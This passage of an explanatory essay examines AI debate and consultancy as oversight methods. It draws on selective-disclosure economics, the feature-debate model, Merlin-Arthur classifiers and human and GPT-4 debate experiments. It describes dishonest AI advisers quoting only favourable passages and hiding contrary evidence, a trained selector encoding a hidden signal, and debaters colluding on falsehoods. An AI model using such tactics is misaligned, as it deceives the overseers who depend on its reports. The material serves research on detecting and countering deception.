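The judge's confidence in A should therefore be 1/(1 + 0.96), or about 51%, even if the three excerpts are worded the same as before and are all verified quotations.

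The table repeats the calculation for sources of different lengths. The last column shows how often a judge who knew the number of passages and reasoned perfectly would reach the right answer, including cases in which the adviser couldn't find three favourable passages.

| Passages in the source | Confidence in A after three favourable excerpts | Questions judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93% | 78% |
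| 5 | 84% | 84% |
| 10 | 62% | 69% |
| 20 | 51% | 52% |
| 50 | 50% | 50% |

The judge does better when the source has five passages than when it has three, even though the adviser has more freedom to choose. Three favourable passages out of five are a majority, so an adviser who can produce them shows the judge how most of the evidence points. An adviser who can produce only two also reveals a lot. In longer sources, almost any adviser can find three favourable passages, so the judge learns almost nothing from seeing them. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) shows more generally that selection can make evidence more informative if the judge expects it, depending on how the random errors in the evidence are distributed.

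More excerpts would help. If the source has 20 passages and the adviser produces ten that favour A, the judge's confidence in A should rise to about 95%, slightly higher than it would with three random passages. A judge who read all 20 and sided with the majority, tossing a coin for ties, would be right about 97% of the time.

In real documents, passages often repeat one another, so even three random ones may be weaker evidence than the calculation suggests. An adviser can also pick the most persuasive of the favourable passages. In *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation*, Bull and Watson (2018) find that genuine evidence can mislead a court if a litigant's private information is strong enough compared with what the evidence appears to show on its own.

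The calculation also assumes that the adviser would argue for A whether or not it was true, as a consultant does in the experiments. If an assistant instead reads the source and then chooses its answer, its choice is itself evidence. If it usually chooses correctly, the judge can reasonably be more than 51% confident, but that confidence comes mostly from the assistant's track record and very little from the three quotations.

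The judge needs to know how the adviser chose the excerpts and how many passages it chose them from. Not knowing the number of passages can make favourable excerpts much weaker evidence. A judge who thought the source equally likely to have three relevant passages or 20 should be about 58% confident after seeing three favourable ones. This is much closer to the 51% justified if there were 20 passages than to the 93% justified if there were three, because an adviser with 20 passages can produce three favourable ones far more often.

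### How well people allow for selection

Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, tested whether people make this kind of adjustment. They assigned 414 students at Columbia University and New York University to be senders or receivers. In each round, a computer picked a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. In the red urn, 45% of the balls carried the letter A and 10% carried D, with B and C in between. The yellow urn had these proportions reversed. The sender saw the urn's colour and a random draw of balls, and chose which balls to show. The receiver then guessed the probability that the urn was red. Senders earned more the higher the guess, whatever the colour, and receivers did better on average by guessing accurately.

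Senders could withhold balls but not fake them. Depending on the version of the game, they could show at most one ball or at most three. The draw was either no larger than that limit, 10 balls, or 50 balls, and both players knew its size. Participants played 30 rounds with changing partners and saw the full draw after each round. The main analysis uses the last 15 rounds, after participants had had time to learn.

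When the draw was no larger than the limit, senders showed only about two-thirds of the balls they could have shown. With a draw of 50, they showed 97% to 100% of the number allowed and mostly picked balls that suggested red. A receiver who checked only for missing balls would have seen nothing wrong. Farina and colleagues therefore conclude that requiring senders to show the full number would change little when the draw is large.

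Receivers became more sceptical as the draw grew, but not enough. After seeing a single A ball, they put the probability of red at 82% on average if it was the only ball drawn, and at 64% if the sender had picked it from 50. The first figure is what Bayes' rule gives for a random ball. The second should have been about 50% if every sender had picked the best of the 50 balls, but some didn't, so a somewhat higher guess was justified. Farina and colleagues therefore compared the guesses with the best possible response to what senders actually did, and found that guesses based on one ball from a draw of 50 were about 10 percentage points too high on average.

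People made errors of roughly the same size when the sender could have shown the whole draw but showed none of it. Their guesses were 10 points too high in the one-ball version and 15 in the three-ball version. Selection caused more error overall because it happened far more often. Farina and colleagues can explain both errors with one assumption, that some receivers take what they see at face value and infer nothing from what they don't.

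They measured how much receivers learned by the correlation between their guesses and the urn's true colour, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one:

| Balls the sender may show | Draw equal to the limit | Draw of 10 | Draw of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Three | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.15 |

Allowing three balls instead of one helped a lot with a draw of 10 and not at all with a draw of 50. The slightly worse result for three balls in the last column isn't statistically significant. Likewise, a modest increase in the quotation limit might not help a judge much if the source is very long.

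The receivers would have had even less information if every sender had cared only about making money. When senders showed one ball from a draw of 50, theory predicted that their choices would carry almost no information, with a correlation of 0.06 even for a perfect receiver. The actual figure was 0.38. Much of the difference came from a minority whom Farina and colleagues call *deception averse*. These senders showed their best balls when the urn was red but often showed poor ones when it was yellow, although this cost them money. They made up 17% of senders in the version with three balls from 50. A debater trained only to win would have no incentive to behave like this, so the results may overstate what a judge can learn from one.

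The set-up also made the receivers' task easier in other ways. They knew the size of the draw, which a judge reading excerpts usually doesn't, and they saw the truth after every round. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a simpler game in which senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of the silence unless they had repeated feedback. A judge who decides about confidential documents may not get that feedback, because they may never find out which verdicts were wrong.

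Seeing part of the evidence doesn't seem to make people more alert to what was left out. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports an experiment in which senders had either one attribute or two that they could disclose. Senders with two revealed more unfavourable information because they expected receivers to become suspicious if they saw only one, but the receivers didn't become more suspicious. The participants were all people, and an AI judge might allow for selective disclosure better or worse than they did.

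### Making the adviser report its search

An adviser could be required to report how many passages it read, what rule it used to select excerpts, and how many contrary passages it found. In the 20-passage example, this report would matter more than the quotations. If the adviser had read everything and found 12 favourable passages and eight contrary ones, the judge should be about 97% confident in A. If it had found only the three favourable passages it quoted and 17 contrary ones, A would almost certainly be false.

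A partial report can be true and still mislead. An adviser could say that it found no contrary passages when it had read only three. Or it could say that it read five passages and quote three that favour A, without explaining why it stopped at five. If it had always planned to read five, the judge knows only that at least three favour A, which justifies 84% confidence in A, as in the table of source lengths. If it read one passage at a time and stopped at the third favourable one, the other two must have been contrary, which justifies 70% confidence. If it needed ten passages to find three favourable ones, the judge should be only about 3% confident.

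A selection rule helps most if the adviser fixes it before reading. For example, quoting the first three passages that mention blood pressure is nearly as good as quoting random ones, as long as a passage's position is unrelated to which answer it favours. But an adviser that has already read the source could try 50 rules and report whichever one produced three favourable passages. To prevent this, the adviser could publish a hash of its rule before getting access to the source, just as a hospital can commit to a report.

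The judge also has to know that the report is true. A quotation checker can confirm that the three excerpts are in the source, but it can't confirm that the adviser read the other 17 passages or counted them honestly. If lying about the search carries no risk, an adviser defending a false answer can file the same report as one defending a true answer. The judge should then ignore both reports and go back to 51%.

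Some claims about a search are easier to check than others. If the adviser says that the source contains no contrary passage, one verified quotation can refute it, though an opponent or someone else with access has to find the passage. Quoting the source can't refute a claim to have read all 20 passages. That takes a log from the software that supplied them, which a custodian could keep. Even a complete log shows only which passages the adviser opened, not whether the adviser recognized a contrary passage or decided to count it as neutral.

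Farina and colleagues suggest that one can establish that someone is selecting evidence by auditing how they choose what to disclose, or by looking for a consistent bias over many disclosures. The second method may suit AI systems particularly well, because one system can answer thousands of questions. An auditor with access to the full sources could compare them with the system's excerpts and search reports for a sample of those questions. Farina and colleagues also consider replacing excerpts with a compressed summary, like the nutrition label on packaged food, but note that a summary loses information and needs checking too.

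Challenging the adviser's report in front of the judge can do harm. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi model a court case in which one side cross-examines the other to persuade the court that the other side withheld relevant information. Without suitable safeguards, cross-examination makes the court's decisions worse. A judge who can't read the source can't directly tell a fair accusation of withholding from an unfair one, and would need the search log or some other access to the source to settle it.

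## What an opposing debater can correct when space is limited

If the first debater quotes the 9 mmHg fall and leaves out the placebo group's 8 mmHg, a second debater who has read the trial report can quote the placebo sentence, and the quotation checker will confirm it. The judge then has the missing figure without anyone having to accuse the first debater of withholding it or guess at their motives.

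### What an opponent's silence shows

An opponent can also help the judge by not challenging a quotation. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 50% chance that the source contains a passage that undermines the quotation. Suppose also that the opponent would find and show such a passage 90% of the time. If the opponent does not challenge the quotation, the chance that the passage exists falls to (0.5 × 0.1)/(0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5), or about 9%. If the opponent would find it only 20% of the time, silence lowers the chance only to 44%.

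Irving and colleagues built a game around this inference. Two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is before a judge who can't see it. Each may reveal only one pixel during the debate. If Alice says that a certain pixel is green and Bob knows that it isn't, he can reveal it and win, so if he doesn't, he concedes that she is telling the truth. The judge therefore has reason to believe unchallenged claims about pixels that are never revealed. When they tried the game informally, lying was extremely difficult once the players knew how to play, but they left formal experiments for later.

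Bob's silence is evidence because he still has a pixel left to reveal. An opponent who can quote only 250 characters may leave a misleading excerpt unanswered because they need the space for a stronger point. Irving and colleagues want judges to accept such omissions. Competitive debaters lose credit if they don't answer every argument, but a debate between AI systems can only stay short if refuting one argument is enough. So a judge should treat silence as an admission only if the opponent had room to reply and nothing more damaging to say.

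The opponent also needs the same access to the source. A critic who received only a summary of the trial report can't quote its appendix. A much stronger debater may also tell lies that a weaker one can't refute. Using two copies of one model makes the debaters equally strong, though both copies might overlook the same passage. Whoever speaks last can quote something the other has no turn to answer. Irving and colleagues suggest having the debaters write at the same time, or holding the debate twice with the order reversed.

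Finally, the debaters must not gain by cooperating. If both are rewarded when both appear honest, they could agree on false statements that are consistent with each other.

### When an opponent can replace suspicion

In the earlier example of a hospital that approves any drug with an expected benefit of at least 1.5 mmHg, manufacturers with benefits of 0 or 1 could get approval by staying silent along with the better ones. Now suppose a rival firm has access to the same figures and wants every drug rejected. It will reveal any benefit of 0 or 1. If the rival reveals nothing, the hospital can safely approve the drug. The hospital therefore decides correctly every time, even if it infers nothing from the manufacturer's silence.

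*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines when competition between interested parties draws out the evidence. A well-informed decision-maker who reasons strategically may not need competition, because suspicion alone can do this. For other decision-makers, competition is not enough in general, but if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, it can reduce or even remove the need for prior knowledge and strategic reasoning. Gentzkow and Kamenica summarize a condition for full disclosure from the same paper, which is that whatever the truth is, at least one party must want it known. A debate with one correct answer meets this condition because the honest debater always wants the judge to know which answer is correct.

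To correct a misleading excerpt, the honest debater must be able to show the judge the missing evidence. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) proves that competition between directly opposed parties can't reduce the information a decision-maker gets if each party has a rich enough choice of evidence, including the option of revealing everything. Without that choice, competition may reduce the information, although the paper shows that the result still holds in some restricted cases. A quotation limit prevents debaters from revealing everything, so the general result doesn't cover debates limited to excerpts.

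A quotation checker doesn't stop debaters from misdescribing their excerpts. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) models parties who can misstate the facts but lose more by larger misstatements. An opponent can expose the first party's distortions but can also add its own. Adding an opponent improves the decision if the opponent loses enough by misstating the facts, for example because the judge punishes debaters caught misdescribing a quotation. A sufficiently sceptical decision-maker can do better with one biased party than with two.

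### Feature debate

Kovařík and Carey (2019) study limited space directly in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, using a model they call *feature debate*. In this model, a world w is an endless list of features w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, each a number between 0 and 1. The debate is about the value of some function f(w), also between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no question, f(w) is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

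1. Both debaters see the whole world, and each chooses an answer, a₁ or a₂.
2. They take turns revealing one feature each for N rounds, so the judge sees 2N features. A coin toss decides who starts.
3. The judge calculates the posterior mean f̂, which is the average value of f over all the worlds that fit the revealed features, weighted by how likely each world was beforehand.
4. The first debater scores |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|, and the second scores the negative of this. The debater whose answer is closer to f̂ wins.

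The debaters can't lie about a feature. The judge updates correctly on each feature but ignores that a debater chose it, like the people in the urn experiment who took the balls they saw at face value.

One debater always wants the judge's final estimate f̂ to be higher, and the other wants it lower. Let f̂_low be the estimate under best play when the debater pushing it up speaks first, and f̂_high the estimate under best play when the debater pushing it down speaks first. f̂_high is at least as large as f̂_low because speaking last is an advantage. By the paper's Lemma 8, the best answers for both debaters are exactly those between f̂_low and f̂_high. The largest possible error is therefore the distance from the truth f(w) to whichever of the two is further away.

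Proposition 9 follows because, if f depends on at most N features, either debater can reveal all of them in its own N turns, whatever the other does. The judge's estimate then equals f(w) whichever debater speaks first, so f̂_low and f̂_high both equal f(w), and the only best answer is the correct one. For example, if the features are excerpts and three of them settle a question, three turns are enough for the honest debater.

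The honest debater can lose if the answer depends on even one more feature than the debate has room to reveal. Suppose the question is whether a drug passed all four of a set of tests. Drugs pass each test 10% of the time, independently of the others, but this drug passed all four. The debate lasts three rounds. The honest debater answers 1 and reveals three passes, which raises the judge's estimate from 0.0001 to 0.1. The dishonest debater answers 0 and spends its turns on passages about packaging. The final estimate of 0.1 is much closer to 0 than to 1, so the false answer wins. A fourth round would have brought the estimate to 1. As passes become rarer, the error in the judge's estimate approaches 1, and in the extreme case that Kovařík and Carey construct, it is exactly 1.

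The judge in this example should have drawn an inference from what the dishonest debater didn't show, as with Bob's unspent pixel. If the drug had failed a test, the dishonest debater could have won by showing that result, and it had three turns to do so. The judge could therefore have concluded that the drug passed the fourth test. The failure comes as much from the judge's reasoning as from the lack of space.

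On other questions, an opposing debater can do less to correct the judge. Suppose each of four amendments to a contract either reverses a clause, switching it on or off, or leaves it alone, with equal probability. Until the judge has seen all four, the clause is as likely to be on as off. In three rounds, neither debater can show all four amendments alone, so either one can keep the judge at 50% by talking about something else. The judge learns little from that debater's silence about the remaining amendment, because no single amendment would expose the false answer. The average error is ½, the same as guessing. If reversals are rare but all four amendments are reversals, the judge becomes confident after each one and changes its mind after the next.

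A dishonest debater can also waste an opponent's space. It might quote a line about the clinic replacing its blood-pressure monitors during the trial, which sounds serious. The honest debater must then quote another line to show that the clinic tested the new monitors against the old ones. In the model, answering one complaint like this can take several turns. If the dishonest debater has enough of them, the honest one never gets to its main evidence.

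Kovařík and Carey propose a check for such failures. If reversing the speaking order changes the debaters' scores a lot, then f̂_low and f̂_high are far apart and the debate is probably not tracking the truth. But passing this check doesn't prove that a debate worked. In the four-tests example, both orders give 0.1 even though the truth is 1.

### Many weak passages and one decisive passage

Short debates work better when each passage is independent evidence. The judge's confidence is then easiest to track in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of A divided by the probability of not-A, because each piece of evidence adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Kovařík and Carey show that if each debater can reveal N pieces, it should reveal its N strongest, and that the order of speaking doesn't matter. The judge's error in log-odds is the difference in total strength between the two sides' unshown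 evidence, so the result is accurate if those totals are roughly equal.

In the example with 20 equally strong passages, suppose that A is true and that 14 passages favour it, while six favour the opposing answer, B. If each debater shows three, the six excerpts cancel out, and by symmetry the judge stays at 50%. The judge doesn't see the other 11 passages for A and three for B. A judge who had read all 20 would be 99.9% confident in A.

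The dishonest debater can find three favourable passages about 96% of the time, and the honest one almost always can. When the dishonest debater finds fewer than three, the judge can tell which debater is honest. Otherwise the judge has to guess, so it is right about 52% of the time overall. A perfect reasoner with a lone adviser achieved the same accuracy, and the two figures also match for every other source length in the earlier table. The opponent therefore doesn't help a perfect reasoner here. It does help a judge who takes excerpts at face value, but only by preventing a mistake. Three favourable excerpts from a lone adviser would make such a judge 93% confident in A, whether or not A was true, and the opponent's three excerpts would bring that confidence back to 50%.

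More rounds would help eventually. With a split of 14 to six, the dishonest debater runs out of passages after its sixth. If the honest debater then shows a seventh, a judge who only adds up the evidence reaches 70%. A judge who knows that there are 20 relevant passages can do better by inferring that all the remaining ones favour A.

Suppose the source also contains one passage that is 99 times as likely to appear when A is true as when it is false. The honest debater shows it with two ordinary passages, the opponent shows three ordinary passages for B, and the judge's confidence in A rises to about 98%. A dishonest adviser working alone would have left that passage out, and a judge who didn't know whether the source contained such strong evidence could have inferred little from its absence. Debate over excerpts is therefore much better at finding a decisive passage than at weighing many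 weak ones.

The debaters' choices can also help the judge tell these cases apart. If each side shows its strongest evidence first, nothing it leaves out is stronger than the last piece it showed. When each side shows one passage per round, three rounds leave 14 of 20 passages unseen. If each side's third excerpt is only 1.05 times as likely under one answer as under the other, those 14 together can shift even odds to about two to one at most. If each side's third excerpt is as strong as its first, as in the original example, the unseen passages could make either answer almost certain.

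Kovařík and Carey also consider arguments too short to convey a whole feature. Each turn reveals one binary digit of one feature, starting with the most significant, as when a debater says that a fall was over 8 mmHg before giving the exact figure. They assume that changing feature i can move the answer by at most L/2ⁱ, and by proportionally less for a smaller change, where L is the most that the answer can vary in total. After N rounds, the error is then at most L/2^⌊√N⌋, where ⌊√N⌋ is the square root of N rounded down. This limit is L/8 after nine rounds and L/16 after 16. The guarantee is useful when a few features matter most, but a question that depends equally on 20 passages doesn't satisfy the assumption.

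### What the digit experiment measured

The 2018 experiment with handwritten digits is close to a feature debate, with pixels as the features. Irving and colleagues kept the judge fixed during the games, so it too did not account for the debaters choosing what it saw. The debaters planned each move by simulating 10,000 continuations and using the judge to evaluate how they would end. When the liar had to commit to a false digit, debate raised the judge's accuracy by 37 percentage points with four pixels, from 48.2% to 85.2%, compared with about 30 points with six. An image counted as a success only if the honest debater won separate games against all nine false digits.

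Having the last word also helped the honest debater. In the six-pixel games with commitment, it won 90.4% of the time when it moved second and 87.4% when it moved first. Without commitment, the figures were 81.5% and 67.4%. By the check that Kovařík and Carey propose, the version without commitment looks much less reliable, and its overall accuracy was also lower. With four pixels and no commitment, the honest debater won only 51.0% of its games when it moved first.

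All these figures compare debate with random pixels. The experiment didn't test a single adviser choosing pixels for one answer, so it can't show how much of the gain came from having an opponent. Liars found it particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9, probably because debaters could reveal only inked pixels. In each pair, the true digit's ink mostly falls where the false digit could also have ink. The difference is a missing stroke, which an honest debater could show only by revealing blank pixels.

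A debater who can use words can get around this by claiming that the place where the stroke would be is blank and challenging the opponent to reveal an inked pixel there. Likewise, an honest debater can't quote the absence of a placebo group, but it can say that the study had none. If the study did have one, the opponent can refute the claim with one quotation.

### Claims that one quotation can refute

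In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) look for the rules that extract the most information from a very short debate. Five aspects of a question each favour one of two answers, giving 32 possible combinations, and the correct answer is the one that at least three aspects favour. Both debaters know which answer each aspect favours. The judge does not, and can hear only two arguments, each of which truthfully shows that one aspect favours the speaker's answer. The rules must specify in advance which arguments win.

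If a single speaker wins by showing any two favourable aspects, the judge is wrong in 10 of the 32 cases. Requiring both aspects to come from {1, 2, 3} or both from {4, 5} reduces this to four, the minimum for one speaker. When two debaters speak at the same time, the judge makes five mistakes under the best rule, counting a coin toss as half a mistake. When one debater replies to the other, the judge makes three under the best rule. Adding an opponent therefore prevents only one more mistake in the 32 cases than the best rule for a single speaker, and only if the opponent speaks second.

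The best rules for replies look arbitrary. Under one, a debater who answers aspect 3 with aspect 4 wins, while one who answers with aspect 5 loses, even though aspects 4 and 5 are equally informative. The rule works because a debater who gives any other reply effectively admits that it can't use aspect 4. People seem to make similar inferences. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students to imagine arguing about which of two television channels was better, using an expert's report for each weekday. Their opponent had cited Tuesday's report, and the students could reply with Wednesday's or Thursday's, both of which supported their side. About 69% found Wednesday's more persuasive, presumably because skipping it would suggest that it supported the opponent.

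The minimum of three mistakes holds only if debaters can do nothing but show aspects that favour them. Glazer and Rubinstein mention another rule that makes no mistakes. The first debater lists three aspects that it says are in its favour, without showing any of them, and the second wins if it can show that one of the three favours its own side. The second debater cannot refute the list if all three aspects really favour the first, but if the first has two or fewer favourable aspects, its list must contain a false entry, which the second can expose with one piece of evidence.

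In the debate over 20 passages, the same rule would raise the judge's accuracy to about 97%, from 52% when each side shows its three best. The debater for A would have to list the locations of 11 passages, a majority, that it says favour A. Its opponent could then quote one that actually favours B, so the judge would read at most one passage. This works only because the passages carry equal weight and the judge can tell which answer a passage favours by reading it alone. The second condition fails for the sentence about the 9 mmHg fall, which would seem to favour the drug when read alone.

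With thousands of passages, even the list would be too long. The debaters could instead use a procedure that Irving and colleagues describe for counting prime numbers. One debater states how many of 2,000 passages favour A, and how many of these are in each half of the source. The opponent names the half with the wrong count, the first debater splits that half again, and so on. After 11 splits they are arguing about a single passage, which the judge can read. The number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the length, but the debaters need to name each part in a way the judge understands, such as by page range in a document.

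### How strong the opponent has to be

The list rule fails if the opponent overlooks the false entry. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) shows how to allow for an imperfect opponent. The judge, Arthur, must classify an image or a record from a small part of it. Merlin selects parts that lead Arthur to the correct class, and Morgana selects parts that lead him to the wrong one. Arthur sees one selection without knowing who made it, and he may answer "Don't know". This setup tests the judge under attack and is not a debate, because Morgana never replies to Merlin.

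Researchers can measure two error rates on test data. The first, ε_c, is how often Arthur fails to give the correct class when Merlin selects, and the second, ε_s, is how often Morgana fools him into giving the wrong one. Each is the rate for whichever class is worse. From these, Wäldchen and colleagues derive a minimum for the average precision of Merlin's selections, which is the chance that another item containing the same selected part belongs to the same class:

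precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/(αB))

Here B is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller. The relative success rate α is how often Morgana exploits the kinds of parts Merlin uses, divided by how often Merlin does. Suppose ε_c is 5%, ε_s is 1%, and B and κ are both 1. If Morgana is as capable as Merlin (α = 1), the precision is at least 94%. If she is only a hundredth as successful, the guarantee drops to 44% even though Arthur's measured error rates are the same, since he may not have faced a strong attack.

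The remaining term, κ, measures how unevenly parts are spread between items. In the paper's example, one class has six pictures that each show a different fruit and one picture that shows six fish. The other class has six pictures that each show a different fish and one that shows all six fruit. Merlin can signal the first class by showing a fruit and the second by showing a fish, and this fails for only one picture in seven. But each fruit appears once in each class, so on its own it is not evidence for either class. Here κ is 6.

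Without an opponent, Merlin and Arthur can also develop a private code. Wäldchen and colleagues trained a system on census records to accept only men and penalized Merlin for revealing a person's sex. When they ignored Morgana, the opponent, Merlin showed the education entry for men and the working-hours entry for women. The entries were genuine, but Arthur learned to infer the person's sex from which one Merlin showed. When they required Arthur to resist Morgana at least 90% of the time, Merlin went back to showing the person's sex directly. Under a heavier penalty, Merlin could no longer convey it, and accuracy dropped to 45%.

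In tests on pairs of handwritten digits, the calculated minimum was always below the measured precision. It was close for larger selections but much too low for very small ones. Nobody can yet confirm that κ is small for a given dataset. The only general upper limit on κ that Wäldchen and colleagues prove is the number of different parts that could be selected from one item, which is enormous for a long document.

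## Experiments in which judges saw only quotations

In the example with 20 passages, debate helped the judge most when a single passage could settle the question. In practice, this works only if the honest debater finds that passage and the judge sees why it matters. Most experiments that test this use the QuALITY stories, and the earliest results were discouraging.

### Early debates that didn't help

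In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a text wrote one argument for the correct answer to a question and one for an incorrect answer. Other people, who had not read the full text, then tried to pick the correct answer, but the arguments didn't help them. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), by much the same team, added a round of counter-arguments. People again did about equally well with and without the arguments, and the team concluded that debate isn't a helpful format for questions of this kind.

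The debaters in both experiments were people, so weak AI models can't explain the results. But Michael and colleagues point out that, besides seeing excerpts, the judges could look at the full text for 90 seconds. A judge may learn more from skimming the story than from two debaters, one of whom is defending a falsehood, and may pay little attention to their arguments.

Michael and colleagues mention two other differences between the earlier debates and their own. Debaters in the earlier experiment never had to defend an argument beyond a single refutation, so they could make a doubtful claim at little risk. The judges also couldn't ask questions. Michael's team hid the story from the judge completely, let the judge ask questions, and let the debate continue until the judge ended it. They made all these changes together, so their better results don't show which change mattered.

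### Human debaters with a hidden story

Michael and colleagues ran 413 sessions between February and August 2023, all with human judges. Their 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, included 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team and six members of the research team. Humans argued in 154 debates and 96 consultancies, and GPT-4 argued in the other 87 debates and 76 consultancies.

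With human debaters, judges picked the correct answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). The researchers estimate that the best achievable accuracy was about 92.5%, because some of the answers marked correct were doubtful. They based this estimate on the debaters' ratings, given after each debate, of whether the marked answer was really correct.

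Judges did better in debate although they saw less of the story. They saw 3.5% of it, or about 970 characters, in an average debate and 5.8% in an average consultancy. Debates were shorter, at 2.7 rounds against 4.0, and consultants quoted slightly more per round than two debaters combined. Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants need more quotations because judges have little reason to believe anything else they say. In a debate, a claim gains some credibility if the opponent can't refute it.

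The judges look less reliable by score than by accuracy. Under the scoring rule, a judge who says 50% at the start and stops gets −1. The average was −0.89 for human debate and −1.24 for human consultancy, so the average judge in a consultancy would have scored higher by saying 50% and stopping. The penalty for extra rounds accounts for only about 0.1 of the loss in debate. A judge who was right 84% of the time and always reported 84% confidence would average about −0.63 before that penalty. Overconfidence explains much of the shortfall. When judges were at least 95% confident after a debate, they were right 88% of the time.

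When GPT-4 argued, judges were 78% accurate in debate and 80% accurate in consultancy, so debate had no advantage. The AI debaters used the space for quotations poorly. Together, they added 127 characters of new quotation per round, out of a possible 500, while human debaters added 362. About 35% of the AI debaters' quoted text repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for human debaters.

GPT-4 was also less convincing than humans when it defended a false answer. Human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4. Judges were less accurate when GPT-4 defended the correct answer (74%) than when it defended a false one. Michael and colleagues think this may be because clumsy lies expose a dishonest consultant, while judges who haven't caught a lie can still suspect an honest one. The 80% accuracy in AI consultancy is therefore weak evidence of how judges would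 do with a single adviser who was good at deceiving them.

The protocols weren't compared under identical conditions. The team introduced consultancy in June and AI debaters in July, and the group of debaters changed over the months. Some sessions also shared a story or a question, so they weren't fully independent of each other, although the significance test assumes they were. The researchers ran further checks with partial controls, but with a p-value of 0.04, even small distortions from these problems could make the result non-significant.

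### AI debaters with a hidden story

Khan and colleagues got much better results from AI debaters. In their final experiment, which began in December 2023, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts of each argument. They recruited 30 human judges and kept 21, chosen for how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions. These judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. They received no feedback after their initial training, unlike the judges of Michael and colleagues, who learned the correct answer after every session. GPT-4-Turbo also judged these questions.

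| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

GPT-4-Turbo scored 92.5% when it could read the story. Debate therefore closed about 62% of the gap between answering blind and answering with the story, and consultancy closed about 13%. The researchers didn't test people with the full text. They expect people reading the story would beat the 89% that QuALITY's unhurried readers scored on the hard questions, because they selected questions more strictly. So the human judges' 88% doesn't mean debate was as good as reading the story. The 60% for people without help comes from a separate experiment with 24 questions. It is above the 50% expected from guessing, so the wording of the questions or answers probably contained clues to the correct answers.

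Each protocol had a static and an interactive version. The judge read a finished transcript in static debate, but could comment or ask the debaters questions after each round in interactive debate. Consultancy needs someone to question the consultant, so in its static version GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions and a person read the transcript. Debate beat consultancy in both versions, though the difference was only narrowly significant in the interactive one (p = 0.048, against p = 0.001 in the static one).

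Human judges were equally accurate in static and interactive debate. This surprised Khan and colleagues, because questions should let a judge steer the debaters towards points still in doubt. AI judges did slightly worse when a model questioned the debaters.

Extra rounds of debate didn't help AI judges either. GPT-4-Turbo was about as accurate after one or two rounds as after six, and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo became clearly less accurate after the second round. In consultancy, accuracy rose with more rounds, as both honest and dishonest consultants became less persuasive. Khan and colleagues think repeated questioning made the judge less inclined to go along with the consultant.

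On these stories, debate seems to help mostly because judges hear evidence chosen by both sides, and less because of the replies. The single-round debates of Parrish and colleagues also presented both sides but didn't help. The reason is therefore more likely to be the 90 seconds their judges had with the text than the lack of further rounds, although their judges were people and the tests with different numbers of rounds used AI judges.

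The reason AI debate worked for Khan and colleagues but not for Michael and colleagues is unclear. Khan's team used GPT-4-Turbo, which was newer and could choose among drafts. But debate had also beaten consultancy in their November 2023 trial, which used the same long-context version of GPT-4 as Michael's team, without extra drafts. That trial didn't limit the length of arguments, so debate may have done better partly because its transcripts were longer. In the final experiment, a consultant could write twice as much per round as each debater, so longer transcripts can't explain debate's advantage there. Other possible causes are the prompts, the choice of questions, and the fixed length of three rounds.

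When wrong verdicts would do serious harm, setting aside the doubtful ones can make the rest more accurate. In static debate, discarding verdicts given with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and judges were right on 94% of those. Combining the verdicts of up to six people who judged the same question raised accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%, depending on how Khan and colleagues weighted confidence. Taking a majority vote over repeated verdicts by GPT-4-Turbo raised its accuracy by about four points in debate but slightly lowered it in consultancy.

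### Why judges chose the wrong answer

Both teams labelled the causes of wrong verdicts. Michael and colleagues did this for sessions with human debaters and consultants, and Khan and colleagues did it for the 161 wrong verdicts that people gave on GPT-4-Turbo's arguments. The table shows the share of wrong verdicts that each cause contributed to. A verdict could have several causes, and a dash means that the team didn't report the category for that protocol.

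| Cause of the error | Consultancy, human adviser | Consultancy, AI adviser | Debate, human debaters | Debate, AI debaters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge couldn't extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 52% | 74% | – | – |
| Honest side used the evidence poorly | 20% | 13% | 46% | 67% |
| Honest side didn't answer its opponent | 0% | – | 21% | 26% |
| Judge was inattentive | 20% | 11% | 38% | 25% |
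| False intuition misled the judge | 24% | 3% | 29% | 5% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 8% | – | 25% | – |
| Answer was hard to show with quotations | – | 5% | – | 26% |
| Answer was only implicit in the story | 8% | 4% | 4% | 14% |

The percentages for human debaters are consistent with only 24 wrong verdicts in debate and 25 in consultancy, so a single session changes a figure by about four points. The two teams also had different error rates, which makes their results look further apart than they are. The judge's failure to get key evidence contributed to an error in about 14% of all consultancies with human consultants and 16% of those with AI consultants. The honest side's poor use of evidence contributed to an error in about 7% of all human debates and 8% of all AI debates.

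Judges in consultancy made mistakes mostly because the consultant kept evidence from them. Khan and colleagues describe dishonest consultants who quoted passages that seemed to support their answer and left out the ones that would have refuted it. Judges often suspected this and asked for contrary evidence, but usually didn't get it. They then couldn't tell whether the consultant was honest and had no such evidence, or was dishonest and hiding it.

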